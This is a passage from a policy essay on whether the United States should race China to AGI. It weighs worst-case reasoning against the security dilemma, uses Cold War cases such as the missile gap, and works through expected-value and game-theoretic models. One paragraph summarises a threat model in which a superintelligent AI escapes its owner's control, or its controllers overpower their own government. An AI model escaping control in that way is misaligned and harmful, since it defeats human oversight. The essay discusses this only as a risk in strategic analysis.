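Beijing also has reasons to doubt that Washington would keep an agreement. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice. The most relevant case is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which had some of the most detailed inspections of any arms agreement. Inspectors repeatedly found Iran within the main limits, but Trump abandoned the deal in 2018 anyway. He could do so easily because it was a political commitment that the Senate had never ratified. An AI agreement would probably take the same form, because ratification needs 67 votes in the Senate.

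Chinese suspicion was evident before the September summit. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage, and that they expected more controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced. The controls came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Washington had not promised to refrain, and Bessent thought competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, according to AsiaOne. But an official in Beijing would understandably hesitate to slow down in exchange for American goodwill.

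Inspections would reassure Beijing about what American companies were building, but they couldn't stop a future president from withdrawing. A long notice period would help somewhat. Japan had to give two years' notice before it left the naval treaty, and the other powers used the time to plan new ships. An AI agreement could require a country to observe the limits and admit inspectors for several months after announcing its departure, so that the other side didn't start the race at a disadvantage.

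## Should the United States assume the worst when intentions are unknown?

Race advocates can defend their position without evidence of what Beijing wants. They argue that outsiders can't see the Chinese leadership's intentions, which may change, so a prudent government prepares for what China could do. Commissioner Michael Kuiken argued this way to Axios in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success. He said he had told his fellow commissioners that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress. He didn't want to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, was less worried about a lack of AI regulation than about being "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

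### Why a prudent state might ignore intentions

This reasoning belongs to realism, a school of thought in international relations. Realists argue that each state has to look after itself because no world government protects states from one another. In 1907 Eyre Crowe, an official in the British Foreign Office, argued that Britain didn't need to decide whether Germany was deliberately seeking mastery of Europe or just drifting towards it. He thought a Germany with the strongest army and the strongest navy would be equally dangerous either way.

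Intentions also change. The political scientist Robert Jervis is best known for explaining how fear produces conflict, but he accepts in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that leaders who are content with the world as it is can't bind their successors. Xi Jinping is 73, and whoever follows him will inherit any AI system China builds now.

Kuiken's distrust of intelligence has some basis too. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953.

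The argument for assuming the worst is stronger for AI than for most weapons, if AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage. Jervis argues that how suspicious a state should be depends on what it would suffer if it trusted a rival and was wrong. A state can wait to see what its rival does if it would survive a surprise, but it has to react to the first ambiguous sign if it could lose everything at once.

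But none of this is evidence for the three claims about Beijing. Kuiken recommended an assumption, as Aschenbrenner did when he told readers to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. People can easily come to repeat a planning assumption as fact. Helberg, who sat on the same commission as Kuiken, told Reuters that China *is* racing.

### How preparation can create the danger

Jervis's article is the classic account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping before the First World War could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British correctly saw it as a threat, but they often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

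Leaders who don't understand the dilemma tend to assume a rival knows they are peaceful. If the rival objects to their weapons, they conclude it is planning an attack. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty that any nation that felt threatened should remember the biblical warning that the guilty flee when nobody is pursuing them. Such leaders also believe they can always "play it safe" by arming more, because they think money is the only cost.

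An American crash programme for AGI would create a severe security dilemma. Because its goal would be a decisive advantage, Chinese leaders would have reason to fear it even if they trusted Washington's motives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even the possibility of one country taking over the world with superintelligence could set off an intense dilemma of this kind. It advises working on safety, alone and with others, and avoiding actions that provoke a race.

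Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The officer who wrote it compared three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. He recommended building. Jervis points out that the officer never considered that neither side might build, which strongly biased the result. Altman left out the same possibility when he wrote that there were two futures for AI and "no third option".

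The objection works best, though, when both sides mainly want to be safe. If Beijing wants dominance for its own sake, reassuring it through American restraint will not make it give up that goal. Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, thinks it quite possible that neither more hostility nor more conciliation from the United States would have ended the Cold War sooner. Critics who invoke the security dilemma are therefore also making a judgement about Beijing's intentions.

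The decision to build the hydrogen bomb shows how hard that judgement can be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. Supporters answered that if the Soviet Union got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". President Truman sided with the supporters in January 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first comparable design in 1955, so the opponents were probably right that there was time to wait. But Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since the late 1940s, so American restraint might not have stopped them.

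### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Early in 1959 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was mass-producing such missiles. American analysts could see very little inside the Soviet Union and had to forecast how many it would deploy. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of histories published by the CIA, include the forecasts that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960, along with the true numbers that analysts worked out later:

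| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force's forecast | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The forecast of Soviet missile deployments for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The analysts mainly misjudged what Soviet leaders would decide, rather than what they could build. The first missile worked, but it was huge and unwieldy, and the leaders chose to deploy only a few while their engineers developed a better one. The analysts saw that testing continued and inferred that large numbers would follow.

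American officials and senators argued publicly about whether to judge Soviet intentions at all. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because the intelligence agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do and not just what they could do. His predecessor had testified a year earlier that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Suspicious senators asked the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, why the method had changed. Dulles replied that the agencies also had more evidence than before. The change improved the forecasts, but as the table shows, they were still far too high.

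The military services' interests affected their estimates of Soviet missile numbers. In a later estimate, the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, expected about 200 missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The Air Force also insisted that Moscow was seeking decisive military superiority. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but came closer to the truth about these missiles, which suggests that American assumptions were partly to blame for the error.

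Better intelligence settled the matter. American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union in August 1960, and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September 1961, the agencies had cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate that the State Department has since published. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The agencies also estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, so Moscow was a real threat, but mainly to America's allies.

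In Obsolete, Lovely compares the commission's AGI proposal to this episode. The two cases are alike in that officials made confident claims about a rival's programme on very little evidence. But the Soviets really were trying to build a large missile force, and had one by the end of the 1960s. Satellites could also count launchers much more easily than they can detect progress in algorithms.

### When the worst was true, and when it stopped being true

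Britain made the opposite mistake about Adolf Hitler. Jervis traces it partly to British beliefs about the First World War, which inclined them to think that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances and that a fairer settlement would satisfy him. Their policy would have suited a Germany that only wanted security, but it "helped destroy Europe" when applied to Hitler. Jervis uses the case to warn that people very alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a state acting out of fear, and critics of the AI race should take that warning seriously.

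However, the case doesn't show that intentions are unknowable. Hitler published his plans for conquest in the 1920s and broke one agreement after another from 1935 onwards. A government that studied his intentions carefully would have armed sooner.

Fear of Hitler also produced the original Manhattan Project. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so the Allies reasonably assumed that Germany was building a bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued. Gwern, in his reply in Obsolete, argues that its leaders should have asked at that point what they would do after winning a race in which they had no competitor. A worst-case assumption can be sensible when a programme begins and false three years later, and by then thousands of people have reasons to keep going.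 If Congress ever funds an AGI programme on the assumption that China is racing, it could at least require regular reviews of that assumption.

### A worked example

A simple model shows what would make preparation by racing worthwhile. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of these quantities.

- **p** is the chance that Beijing is already racing.
- **L** is the loss to the United States if Beijing is racing and Washington is unprepared.
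- **R** is the loss from an avoidable race.
- **q** is the chance that an American crash programme starts a race when Beijing wasn't already in one.

If Beijing is racing, which has probability p, the crash programme prevents the loss L. If it isn't, the programme has a probability q of causing the loss R. The expected benefit of racing therefore exceeds the expected loss if pL > (1 − p)qR, or equivalently p > qR ÷ (L + qR).

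| L | R | q | Racing pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

In the first row, a chance of about one in four that Beijing is racing is enough to justify a crash programme. The second row might fit someone who thinks a race would probably end with people losing control of AI, and that this would be worse than a Chinese lead. The last row is closer to the view of many race advocates, who consider a Chinese victory so terrible that even a 3% chance that Beijing is racing justifies a crash programme. But an avoidable race could be just as terrible. If L and R are both 1,000 and q is still 0.5, the threshold rises to one in three.

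Assuming the worst means setting p to 1. The right-hand side of the inequality then becomes zero, however large q and R are, so the calculation ignores the danger of provoking a race. A planner can assume the worst to see what it would require, but needs to estimate p to decide how much to spend or risk. By late 2026 the public evidence pointed to no Chinese crash programme, so p was probably not close to 1.

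The model also leaves out the danger of a race that is already under way. If Beijing is racing and the United States joins in, Washington may avoid L but takes on the dangers of racing, roughly R, so the benefit of joining falls from L to L − R. In the first row of the table, this raises the threshold from 0.23 to 0.43. In the second row, racing is never worthwhile, even if Beijing is certainly racing. This version somewhat overstates the case against racing, because a reckless Chinese project could lose control of its AI whether or not Americans were competing with it, and L should include that risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible.

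The other omission is that a government has options besides racing and doing nothing. It could protect its laboratories against theft, spy more on Chinese data centres, and negotiate contracts that it would activate only if China made a move. Suppose these measures would prevent 60% of the loss L and had only a 5% chance of starting a race. With L at 100 and R at 60, as in the first row, they beat doing nothing if p is above about 0.05, and a crash programme beats them only if p is above 0.40. So for a wide range of beliefs about Beijing, a cautious government would prepare without racing. Kuiken is right that intelligence agencies can miss things, but better intelligence is one of the cheapest of these measures, and it showed that the missile gap did not exist.

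### What formal models add

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions that they think race advocates need. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. Like *Panda vs. Eagle*, they warn that a rival might attack first. They also argue that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its owner if it escaped control. Such an AI would probably have to improve very fast to give a decisive lead, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own government, so an American victory might end American democracy.

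They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so even very imperfect inspection could work. But the result depends on giving a lone racer only 2 points. An advocate who thinks the United States could control superintelligence and keep its democracy would give it more than 10, which would turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

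Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state would build superintelligence. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it put China's chance at 5%, the same reasoning would lead it not to build. The decision therefore depends on an estimate of what Beijing will do, which the precautionary argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

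*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, leaves open which game the two countries are playing. In its model, each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or speeds up by neglecting safety. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one speeds up, the slower country still has a chance x, less than half, of finishing first. If either speeds up, both lose c because of the added danger.

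The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left-hand side is a country's average gain from speeding up while the other doesn't. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, for example, the gain is 24. If c is 10, each country speeds up whatever the other does. If c is 40, neither wants to speed up first, and mutual restraint is stable as long as each trusts the other. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime, but only if each country can detect cheating.

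Even when c is large, a country in this model should speed up if it expects its rival to. This apparent support for assuming the worst depends on how the model treats danger. Once one country has sped up, both face the full danger c, so the second can speed up without adding to it. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work might change. In the example above, if a second reckless project added more than 24 points of danger, a country would do better to stay careful even if its rival raced.

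Newer models haven't settled the question either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, finds that the United States and China would do best by cooperating, but that in a single round each would choose to sabotage the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

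The 2025 RAND model also gives both countries the same information and the same view of the risks and rewards, so it can't represent a rival whose intentions are unknown. Many Chinese engineers and investors expect to copy an American breakthrough quickly. If their government agrees, it may see little advantage in coming first. American planners who assume that Beijing values coming first as much as they do could then start a race that China had little reason to enter.
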